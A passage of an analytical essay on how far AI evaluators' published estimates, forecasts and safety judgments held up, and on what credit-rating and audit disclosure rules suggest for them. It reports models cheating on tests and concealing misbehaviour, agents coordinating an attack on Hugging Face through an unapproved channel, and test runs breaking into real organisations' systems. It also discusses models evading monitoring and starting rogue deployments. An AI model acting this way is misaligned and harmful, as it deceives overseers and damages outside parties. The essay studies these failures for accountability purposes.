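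In its post, METR also tested other reasonable choices. Leaving out publicly available tasks would have cut the Opus 4.6 figure to 7 hours 11 minutes. Using other curves reduced recent models' horizons by up to 35%, and allowing for errors in the human completion times might reduce the Opus 4.6 figure by 25–40%. Most results stayed inside the interval, but nearly all the changes lowered the estimates. A reader who knew this would have guessed that the true value was probably below 12 hours.

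Because METR publishes its data and code, outsiders can check its work for problems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks, and the new estimates better predicted results held back from the fitting. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasts that extended the early trend relied partly on progress through this easier range.

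### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) reported how the result changed with the treatment of these attempts:

| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What the treatment assumes |
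|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol couldn't have done the tasks honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are representative |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Sol could have done them honestly too |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

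The choice of how to score cheating had made little difference seven months earlier. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes when it counted cheating as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted cheating as success. Evaluators should report results under each scoring rule even when the difference is small, because the choice of rule can determine the result for the next model.

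METR said that none of the three values (11, 71 and 270 hours) was a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. No later finding has shown which value was most accurate, and it may be impossible to tell.

Publishing all three estimates was much better than publishing only the standard one. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the standard method made Sol look roughly as capable as Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only the 11.3 hours and its interval might have concluded that OpenAI was four months behind Anthropic.

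### Forecasts with a date

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a numerical forecast with a deadline, which is rare in an evaluation. METR estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become in the next six months if past trends continued. It extrapolated from many plausible combinations of current ability and growth rate, and took the 97.5th percentile as its worst case, which was a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR added that most ways of doing the calculation gave an upper bound below 20 hours, and that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend.

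For OpenAI's models, the bound seems to have held. In June, two months after the deadline, METR's standard method still put the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours. But if cheating counts as success, Sol exceeded the bound about twentyfold, so whether the bound held depends on how cheating is scored, which the forecast didn't account for.

The March correction shows how easily a revised measurement can change whether a forecast held. If METR had made the same forecast about every developer's models, the original estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 would have exceeded the bound in February, and the corrected estimate of 12 hours would have fallen within it in March. A resolution rule that relies on a published measurement therefore has to state which version counts and whether later corrections change the result.

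METR used this forecast to judge the safety of OpenAI's agents over the same six months. It concluded that, if the trend held, the agents were unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to be able to acquire and defend the resources to run independently of people. Nothing public from those months contradicts either claim. But tenfold is far above any speedup anyone has measured since, so METR deserves little credit for being right about that claim.

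On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts the estimate from Anthropic's own index at 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and METR's broader range at 1.3 to 3. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it called that share very uncertain.

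Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If his forecast and METR's estimate measure the same thing, the forecast was probably too low, though METR's broader range just reaches it. METR also warned that its index may exaggerate real progress and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Because METR's estimate is uncertain and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, outsiders can't use the estimate to judge a forecast with much confidence.

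In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon METR measured by the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Ten months before the deadline, Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts for software had been much too conservative. She guessed that AI agents would reach over 100 hours on software tasks by December, if anyone could measure it.

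She revised her forecast publicly, kept the old figures and explained the change, as good record-keeping requires. But the original forecast may be impossible to settle. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so it could not use its tasks to distinguish 24 hours from 40. In November it released a new version with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes that version. Whether a figure from the new tasks should settle a forecast about the old ones is a matter of judgment, and someone should have decided it in January.

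### The UK institute's doubling time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a similar horizon for hacking, using tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. The UK government repeated the estimate when it announced the institute's first report on AI trends.

By February 2026 the institute's internal estimate was 4.7 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives all three findings together and says it is unclear whether the newest models mark a faster trend or a single jump.

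If the horizon doubles every eight months, the November figure, it grows nearly threefold in one year and eightfold in two. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the February figure, it grows almost sixfold in one year and about 34-fold in two. A government that planned its defences around the November figure would have expected eightfold growth to take two years, but the February figure implied about 14 months.

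The acceleration that AISI describes probably explains only part of the change. The February estimate covers a period starting in late 2024, most of which came before November 2025. If the horizon had doubled every eight months until then, it would have had to double about every seven or eight weeks over the winter to match the February trend over the whole period. It seems more likely that the November estimate also understated the rate of growth in its own period, or that it covered a longer one.

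The stated uncertainty wouldn't have helped readers much. AISI reports that leaving out any single model shifts the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the result doesn't depend on one model. But that range doesn't measure how far the next models might depart from the trend, and they departed from it almost immediately.

The eight-month doubling time was wrong as a guide to the following six months. The institute says that its curve is "not a future prediction", but people who read such a figure will use it to plan. An evaluator that expects this could add a forecast, such as an 80% range for the horizon of the best model six months later, and begin its next report by stating whether the result fell within that range.

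The newest estimates have the same weakness as METR's. AISI's test has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five. When a model passes nearly everything, the test can show that its horizon is long but not how long. AISI also capped each model at 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task, so its estimates understate what the models can do. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

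### Safety judgments and the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed break-ins by models under test. Evaluators had mostly assessed something other than whether those models were safe.

| Assessment | What it assessed | How it relates to the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Whether OpenAI's agents could soon greatly speed up AI research or survive independently | Left out alignment and sabotage inside the company; its six months ended before July |
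| AISI's hacking estimates, November 2025 and February 2026 | How hard a hacking task models can complete | Covered the ability to break in, not whether a model would do so unasked |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Whether agents inside four developers could run without people's knowledge or permission | Closest to the risk, though about agents at work in the companies |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Ability in software and research | Did not test alignment, but commented on OpenAI's ability to catch misbehaviour |

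None of these assessments was designed to check whether the test environments were sealed. Evaluations before release usually inform the decision whether to release a model, but these models did harm while evaluators and developers were still testing them. A reader who took a favourable release assessment as evidence that testing was safe would have misread it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) deserves the most credit. METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust, and it expected that robustness to increase substantially in the following months.

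That July, OpenAI agents used an unapproved message board to coordinate a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes. The attack is broadly consistent with METR's warning, but OpenAI had started the agents for a test, so it is debatable whether this was a rogue deployment. METR had also given no probability and no measure of robustness, so although people can reasonably call its report prescient, nobody can score its accuracy.

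METR's 26 June report on GPT-5.6 Sol looks worse in hindsight. METR had seen the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and OpenAI had told METR about further incidents. METR called this a reassuring sign that OpenAI could catch catastrophic misalignment, reasoning that a company that notices minor misbehaviour would probably notice more serious kinds. The attack on Hugging Face took place within three weeks of the report, and OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July.

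An attack that continues for days is evidence against the idea that OpenAI would notice serious misbehaviour quickly, but it isn't conclusive, because METR had praised the monitoring of OpenAI's internal deployments and the attack began in a test environment. METR also warned in the same report that future models might learn to evade monitoring, and that nobody could check this without deep access to internal systems. METR's reassurance seems to have been too general. If METR had written that OpenAI would detect unauthorised activity by its agents within 24 hours, and stated whether that included tests, the events of the summer would have shown whether the claim was right.

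The incidents at Anthropic show that a record can stay clean only because nobody checks it. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The tests ran in environments belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

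The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic discovered them on 24 July. The two affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything. For about three months, an honest list of Irregular's known failures would have omitted all of them. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one. An evaluator that reports no known failures should say how it searched for them.

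### How two evaluators reviewed their own failures

Irregular later published findings from its internal investigation. By then, Meta and OpenAI had also reported that models had reached outside organisations during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular's account gave no total number of incidents, only terms such as "several" and "a handful", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular argued that the cases already public came from a single test scenario and were not materially separate incidents.

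Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He is right about the harm, since each organisation suffered its own intrusion. But Irregular is partly right when it comes to judging an evaluator's reliability, because ten failures with one cause are weaker evidence of general carelessness than ten with different causes. Irregular could have addressed both concerns by publishing the numbers of causes, runs and affected organisations. Without those numbers, as Woodward said, an outsider could not prove anything in the post false.

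AISI handled its own failure better. During a routine hacking evaluation that began on 25 July, models from OpenAI and another developer sometimes went beyond the scope of the test. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August. In its technical report, it named the models, described the incidents, stated how many there were and when they were detected, and promised an independent review. A spokesperson told The Record that AISI had found no harm and had notified the people and platforms affected.

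Ranking these evaluators by their published incidents would put them in the wrong order, because AISI has a definite number of failures and Irregular has a vague one, which readers might underestimate. Irregular was also not responsible for every incident that summer. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery points out that the attack on Hugging Face did not involve the company, and warns that treating failures with different causes as one can lead organisations to the wrong remedy.

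### Forecasters who grade themselves

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, offers a useful model for evaluators. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might progress, and in February 2026 it published grades for the scenario's predictions for 2025. Forecasters may grade their own predictions too generously, but readers can challenge both the forecasts and the grades when they are public.

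Even an honest grader can't reliably assess a forecast if the outcome was poorly measured. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had initially overestimated uplift, the extra speed that programmers get from AI, but a reader argued in a comment on its blog that the data were too poor to judge. As far as the reader knew, only one study, by METR, had timed people at work, and the rest relied on impressions. The reader also pointed to the system card for Opus 4.6, where the reported individual speed-ups ranged from 30% to 700%.

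The project also explains its revisions. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of its forecasters, Daniel, moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's enlarged set of tasks and its results for newer models. Forecasters use evaluators' measurements, so a correction needs to reach those forecasters as well as the evaluator's own readers.

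By November, two commentators disagreed about whether events were ahead of or behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Mowshowitz took METR's finding about Anthropic as evidence that they were several months ahead. Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they were far behind, because data from OpenAI and Google showed AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than the scenario or extensions of METR's trend implied. They disagreed partly because Mowshowitz looked at how fast a developer's models improve on tests, while Naam looked at what employees can hand over to the models.

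Naam's criticism applies more to people who extended METR's trend to ordinary work than to METR's measurements. METR had cautioned that its tasks were tidier than real jobs. In January it published a note by a main author of the original paper, who thought many readers overstated the precision of the horizons and drew unsupported conclusions (METR, 2026). The November update supports this caution. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. But METR also used the trend in its own safety judgments, assuming that tests overstate real ability. If Naam is right, that assumption was sound and METR's upper bounds were cautious.

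### Why these cases can't show calibration

Checking calibration requires stated probabilities, and these cases include very few. Cotra stated some, and METR's bound for April 2026 was a 97.5th percentile. Even a perfectly calibrated evaluator would miss one such bound in 40, on average, so we can learn almost nothing about calibration from a single bound, whether it holds or fails.

The cases aren't independent. AISI's eight-month doubling time, Cotra's January forecast and Greenblatt's estimate of research speed all seem to have understated the pace of progress, but all three may reflect the same surprise if progress sped up unexpectedly in late 2025 and early 2026. In that case, they are weaker evidence that evaluators habitually underestimate AI than three separate errors would be.

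Most of the examples come from METR because it publishes the most, including its mistakes. Comparing its error count with that of an evaluator that publishes less would penalise it for openness. Yet even METR says that its page of time horizons isn't a complete record of the most capable models. Limited staff time is a good reason for gaps, but readers can't calculate an error rate without knowing which assessments are missing. The comparison with the summer's incidents has a similar flaw, because it starts from cases where something went wrong and omits assessments after which no incident followed.

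Confidence intervals for a time horizon are harder to check than forecasts, because no later event reveals the true horizon. An evaluator can only measure again with better tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased its tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR had still measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks and estimated the rest. It could now do a better check by running older models on the longer tasks it introduced in November and publishing how many of the new estimates fall inside the intervals it originally gave.

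## What published records did for credit rating and auditing

Nobody requires AI evaluators to publish their past verdicts in a common format, so outsiders have to piece their records together from reports and corrections. In credit rating and auditing, where the company being assessed usually pays the assessor, US lawmakers responded to scandals by requiring some measure of how well assessors do their work.

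A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, typically on a scale from AAA down to C. In 2007 and 2008, many highly rated investments built from mortgages and other loans defaulted. Many observers partly blame inflated ratings for the financial crisis, as Dimitrov, Palia and Tang note in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010, was the main response.

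### Default and transition tables

In June 2007, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, adopted rules that made registered credit rating agencies publish statistics on their performance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, called for better disclosures in *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2010), and the SEC revised the required format in 2014. Eleven agencies were registered in June 2026, according to the SEC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request*.

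The instructions in the SEC's *Application for Registration as a Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization (NRSRO)* require separate tables for one, three and ten years and for each class of borrower, such as companies or insurers. Each table takes all the ratings in force on one date and shows what had become of them by the end of the period. This invented example covers three years and uses three grades, where a real scale has about twenty:

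| Grade at start | Number | High at end | Middle at end | Low at end | Default | Paid off | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 80% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Middle | 300 | 5% | 70% | 8% | 3% | 9% | 5% |
| Low | 100 | 0% | 6% | 44% | 15% | 10% | 25% |

The default rate rises from 1% to 3% to 15% down the table, so the agency ranked the three groups correctly by risk. The other columns show how stable its grades were. Of the 200 borrowers that started at High, 160 were still High three years later, 20 had fallen to Middle and 2 to Low.

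The table counts only the grade at the end of the period, so it misses cases where the agency cut a borrower from High to Low and then restored it. The table also doesn't show when the agency noticed trouble. Two High borrowers defaulted, and the agency may have downgraded them two years earlier or the day before. The one-year table helps with timing, because a borrower that the agency downgraded early enough would start its last year in the Low row, while one that it downgraded at the last minute would still count as a High borrower that defaulted.

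The withdrawn column deserves suspicion, because an agency could withdraw a rating when the borrower gets into trouble. The SEC partly prevents this by making the agency count a default even if it withdrew the rating on the day of the default or later. But a quarter of the Low borrowers left the table for unstated reasons, and the agency may no longer be watching them.

An agency can't put more flattering statistics in the same document. It may add only a short note on the method's strengths and limits, and links to figures elsewhere. It must post the tables online within ten business days of filing them and send a free written copy to anyone who asks. It also gives the SEC a list of its largest customers and details of its revenue, but can ask the SEC to keep both confidential.

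### Rating histories and the delay before release

A table of totals doesn't show how an agency treated a particular borrower, which requires the dated history of its ratings. In February 2009 the SEC began by requiring agencies to publish, after a six-month delay, the histories of a random 10% of the ratings that borrowers or sellers had paid for, in each class with at least 500 such ratings. This sample was enough to estimate ordinary performance but could easily miss the worst cases. If an agency had made five disastrous mistakes, there was about a 59% chance that a 10% sample contained none of them.

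According to GAO, the SEC then also required agencies to publish full histories of all ratings first issued after 26 June 2007, with a longer delay than for the sample. As of June 2026, eCFR's *§ 240.17g-7 Disclosure requirements* allowed a delay of 12 months when the borrower or seller paid for the rating and 24 months otherwise. The 24-month delay probably protects agencies that rely on subscription income, since few people would pay for ratings that soon became free. Agencies publish the histories in a machine-readable file and update it at least monthly, so outsiders can calculate their own statistics.

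A year's delay in publication does little damage to a record of bond ratings, because many bonds last ten years or more. The same delay would make an AI evaluator's verdict nearly useless to a buyer, since the developer may have replaced the model by then. It would do less harm to the evaluator's track record, because a buyer can still learn something from last year's verdicts about whether the evaluator tends to miss security flaws, provided the evaluator hasn't changed its methods.

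### The form that accompanies a rating

The same rule requires an agency to publish a form with each rating action, such as a new rating or a downgrade. The agency must make the form available to the people who can see the rating, who may all be subscribers.

The agency must state on the form which version of the method it used, what kinds of risk the rating leaves out, how good the data were, and whether missing documents would have helped. It must also say who paid for the rating and whether that customer bought other services from it in the past year. If the agency revises a rating because it found that a conflict of interest had influenced an earlier one, it must describe the conflict and its effect. An employee responsible for the rating signs a statement that no other business influenced it.

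One credit rating disclosure would be especially useful in AI evaluation: a list of the five assumptions that would change the rating most if they proved false, with an example of how each affects it. A limit of five would keep an AI evaluator's list short enough to be useful.

The other is the expected probability of default, which readers can compare with the published tables. Suppose the forms for the 100 Low borrowers in the example gave each an 8% chance of defaulting within three years, and 15 defaulted. If 8% was right and the defaults were independent, 15 or more would default only about 1% of the time. Defaults bunch together in recessions, so this is weaker evidence of bad calibration than it looks, but it is still more evidence than anyone has about the calibration of most AI evaluators.

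### Whether ratings improved

The best-known study found that corporate bond ratings were lower after Dodd-Frank. Dimitrov and colleagues compared ratings from 2006 until July 2010 with those from then until May 2012. Other things being equal, the odds that a bond had a speculative grade (one that signals a substantial risk of default) were 1.19 times as high in the later period. If 30% of bonds had such grades before, about 34% would have them after.

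Investors also paid less attention to downgrades. Before the Act, bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% after a downgrade, and afterwards by 0.65%. The fall in share prices shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%. The response of bond prices to upgrades didn't change.

Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to the penalties. An agency that gives a good grade to a company that later defaults may face a lawsuit or regulatory action, but hardly anyone challenges a poor grade for a company that survives. So agencies protect themselves by giving lower grades, and investors learn to discount the downgrades. The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, because the two dominant agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, had more reputation to protect there. In those industries the odds of a speculative grade more than doubled.

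The study also reports that the odds of a "false warning" rose 1.84 times, but this figure needs care because it counts any speculative grade as a false warning if the bond doesn't default within a year. A bond with a 5% annual chance of default deserves a speculative grade, yet that grade will count as a false warning 19 times out of 20.

The falling response to downgrades may have another cause. Regulation FD forbids companies to tell favoured market participants important news before the public, but rating agencies were exempt until Dodd-Frank. *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2017) summarises a study of ratings from 2006 to 2014, which found that downgrades became more likely to follow companies' earnings announcements. *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), by the same researchers, concludes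 that agencies received less bad news in private and so downgraded later. A downgrade issued after the bad news is public gives investors little new information. Agencies argued that the change was unlikely to affect their access much. If the researchers are right, Dodd-Frank required better ratings but took away some of the information agencies needed to produce them. AI evaluators could have the same problem if they gain a duty to publish but lose access.

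Caution also harmed borrowers. In *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, Arthur and Rabarison (2021) compared low-rated firms with similar unrated firms. After the Act, the low-rated firms cut their borrowing and investment significantly more, apparently to avoid another downgrade.

Results are more mixed outside the corporate market and for particular kinds of bond. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that Standard & Poor's gave US state governments higher and more stable ratings after the Act, with fewer downgrades and more upgrades. The opposite happened to companies, though higher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2022), in *Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings*, found that the Act's effect on how much investors learned from rating changes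 depended on the asset's complexity.

*The Game Changer* looked at companies near the border between investment grade and speculative grade. After the reform, they were less likely to seek a third rating, typically from Fitch, and a third rating had much less effect on borrowing costs when the first two agencies disagreed. The drop in third ratings could be an improvement, since a company may seek one only because it dislikes one of the first two. But Dodd-Frank also required regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules, which probably gave companies less reason to care which side of the border they were on. AI developers might shop for favorable evaluations more eagerly once a law attaches benefits to a pass.

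None of these studies isolates the effect of publishing a record. Dodd-Frank changed liability, penalties, access and disclosure together, and Dimitrov and colleagues' post-reform data end two years before the SEC adopted its revised tables and the new form. Their results are a reason to be wary of one-sided penalties. There is no good evidence either way on whether default tables make ratings more accurate.

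Publishing track records may have only a small effect. A table of past defaults helps accurate rating agencies win business only if the people who choose the agency want accuracy, and a borrower usually wants a high grade. Similarly, a developer choosing an AI evaluator usually wants a favorable verdict. Published records would matter more if insurers and large buyers, rather than developers, decided which evaluators were acceptable, because they have more to lose from a wrong verdict.

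### How inspectors check auditors

An auditor checks whether a company's accounts are accurate. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the SEC. It inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if they audit 100 or fewer. Its inspectors review the files from some of a firm's audits, so they can find bad work before a client collapses.

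The Board publishes the deficiencies it finds in individual audits without naming the clients. Readers can't treat the share of inspected audits with deficiencies as a firm's overall error rate, because inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits.

Criticisms of the firm's quality control, meaning how it trains, supervises and reviews its staff, are private at first. Under the Act, the Board may publish them only if the firm fails to address them to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the inspection report. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix the problems, and perhaps less reason to dispute every sentence with the inspectors.

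However, clients and investors may learn of criticisms very late. In October 2011 the Board published quality-control criticisms of Deloitte from a 2007 inspection, the first time it had done so for one of the four largest firms. Clients had chosen or kept Deloitte for years without knowing about them. When the Board publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it had no criticisms or the firm dealt with them in time.

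There is fairly encouraging evidence that inspection itself improves audits. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whose auditors couldn't be inspected because foreign governments refused to let the inspectors in. Companies whose auditors were open to inspection received more warnings that they might not survive and reported serious weaknesses in their financial controls more often. They also showed less sign of manipulating their earnings. The extra warnings could simply reflect more caution, as with the rating agencies, but caution on paper wouldn't explain the difference in earnings manipulation.

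Studies differ on whether anyone uses the published reports. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman, in *Auditing the Auditors* (2010), found that clients didn't seem to treat the reports as a useful signal of quality. *When the PCAOB Talks, Who Listens?* (Abbott, Gunny and Zhang, 2013) looked at small audit firms whose reports cited one serious kind of deficiency, a failure to notice that a client had broken accounting rules. Clients of those firms were more likely to replace them with a firm that had no such finding. Albert Nagy, in *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (2014), found that firms lost market share after the Board made its criticisms of their quality control public.

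These results can be reconciled. A client may learn little from a routine list of deficiencies, but much more from a grave finding or from a firm's failure to fix a problem it has known about for a year. Large companies also have few alternatives to the big audit firms, so bad publicity can do those firms less damage. AI evaluators are small, but a developer that needs a model's biology or hacking abilities tested may likewise have only two or three to choose from.

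### Where the comparison breaks down

A default is a much better test of a credit rater's judgment than most AI failures are of a safety evaluator's. The SEC counts a default if the borrower misses a payment of principal or interest, if the investment's principal is written down, or if the rating agency itself declares a default. These events have dates, and nobody has to decide whose fault they were. If criminals use an AI model in an attack, people may argue for years about whether the model made any difference.

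Defaults are also frequent. The invented agency saw 26 defaults among 600 borrowers in three years, enough to compare how its grades performed. Over the same period, there may be no catastrophes against which to score an AI evaluator.

A rating agency can also keep monitoring a borrower and downgrade it if its finances weaken. Many AI evaluators lose access when the test ends, and the developer may change the model the next week. A table of their verdicts would therefore mix bad judgments with judgments they never had a chance to revise. It would need a column for models the developer had materially changed, just as the rating table has one for debts that borrowers have paid off.

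Audits can be checked even when outcomes are scarce, because an inspector can reopen the file and review the work. But the inspector compares that work with detailed standards that the profession already accepts, and AI evaluation has few of these. An inspector could establish that an evaluator read the transcripts it claimed to, followed its registered plan and calculated its margins correctly. But two competent inspectors might disagree about whether the evaluator was right that a model wasn't secretly working against its developer. Tests with planted flaws would be more useful for checking that judgment than a review of the paperwork.

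### Whether the record should go to the public or an overseer

Kalkar and colleagues (November 2026) lean towards disclosure to overseers. They propose combining evaluator performance trends across many evaluations, removing names, and sending the results to accredited certification bodies, validation institutions, standards bodies and policymakers, who would use them to improve standards, methods and training.

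The proposal is sensible for that purpose. If most evaluators miss the same kind of flaw, the fault probably lies in their shared method, and naming them would add little. But combined figures can't help anyone choose an evaluator. An average miss rate of 20% among ten evaluators could mean that all ten miss 20% of dangerous models, or that eight miss 10% and two miss 60%. Anonymity would also be hard to maintain in such a small field. A trend in biology evaluations might point to SecureBio even if nobody named it.

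Under the same proposal, the body that licenses evaluators would receive every full report, so it could compile a record for each evaluator by name and see which two of the ten to worry about. Others, such as an insurer or a hospital buying a model, would not have that information and would have to rely on the body to act on it.

Brundage and colleagues would make more information public. They want policymakers to set up an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. This nonprofit would have government-approved standards and the power to hold auditors accountable, for example by revoking their accreditation. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund analysis of the quality of audits and auditors, and to publish the results. AI companies are awkward funders because they would be helping to pay for assessments of their own auditors. Insurers have a better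 incentive because they lose money when an evaluator wrongly clears a model.

The experience of credit rating and auditing favours publishing part of an evaluator's record and leaving the rest to an overseer. Evaluators can publish a list of their verdicts and the outcomes under their own names, as rating agencies do with default tables. The list should include false alarms as well as misses. Otherwise evaluators may fail models to protect themselves, much as Dimitrov and colleagues think rating agencies lowered ratings to protect themselves. Readers can't check that the list is complete, so an overseer with access to the files should.

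When an overseer criticizes an evaluator's internal practices, it is better to let the evaluator correct them privately first, because publishing the criticisms immediately could expose a developer's secrets or make the evaluator less candid with the overseer. Twelve months is too long for this in AI, since developers could release several models based on tests that the overseer already knew were faulty. Sixty days would be more reasonable. Meanwhile, the overseer could disclose only that it had an unresolved criticism and which type of evaluation it affected, so that buyers knew to ask about it before relying on the evaluator's next verdict.

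## When disclosure comes relative to the decision

The timing of a disclosure largely determines who can still act on it. A buyer who learns of a problem with an evaluator or a model after signing the contract may be unable to do anything about it. Other people who rely on evaluations have different deadlines. A developer may decide to release a model months before a hospital decides to buy it, and criminals may find its weaknesses months after that.

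| When | What the evaluator can disclose | Who can still act |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | Its plan, conflicts of interest and days of access | The developer and the evaluator, who can change the plan; an overseer who sees it |
| Before the release decision | Findings so far, and what it hasn't tested | The developer, which can fix, restrict or delay the model; a regulator with power to step in |
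| At release | Findings, methods and error rates | Customers and insurers who haven't committed themselves; the developer, if it releases in stages |
| After release | New findings and corrections | Customers who can stop using the model; the developer, if it can patch it; later buyers |
| After an incident | What happened and under what conditions | The victims; anyone with a similar setup; regulators and courts |

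*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched 519 evaluations in 75 system cards with the organisations that ran and funded them. Developers had run 68% of the evaluations themselves and had funded some of the outside evaluators. If such conflicts of interest are disclosed before testing, an objection could still lead the developer to choose another evaluator. A reader who learns of them along with the results can only trust the results less. The public rarely hears of a test before it starts, because announcing it could reveal an unreleased model, but an evaluator can publish its funding and business ties at any time without mentioning a model.

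Before the release decision, the developer can act on almost any finding, and nobody outside the company faces much danger from the model yet. Usually, only the developer hears the finding. For example, the contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treat the output of unreleased models as confidential.

After release, the usefulness of a disclosure depends largely on whether people can undo their decisions. A developer can change a model for everyone overnight if it runs the model on its own servers, but it can't recall downloaded copies. On 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Companies already using Astra could still limit its access, but they couldn't have considered the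 finding when they chose it.

An incident report is mostly useful to people who might suffer the next incident. When Anthropic's models reached the internet from Irregular's test environments, any other developer using those environments had reason to check its own tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a reporting system for such events and suggests that existing regulators could often act on the reports. It also supports safe harbours, which protect outside evaluators from legal trouble, so that more people can look for problems after release.

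### What a report is worth before and after the decision

Suppose a customer is deciding whether to adopt an AI system. It will gain 20 if the system is sound and lose 100 if it is flawed, and 10% of such systems are flawed. If the customer adopts the system without a report, it can expect to gain

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

Now suppose an evaluator reports first. It catches 80% of flawed systems and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and the customer adopts only systems that the evaluator clears. The customer then adopts 90% of the sound systems and 20% of the flawed ones, so it can expect to gain

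0.9 × 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 14.2.

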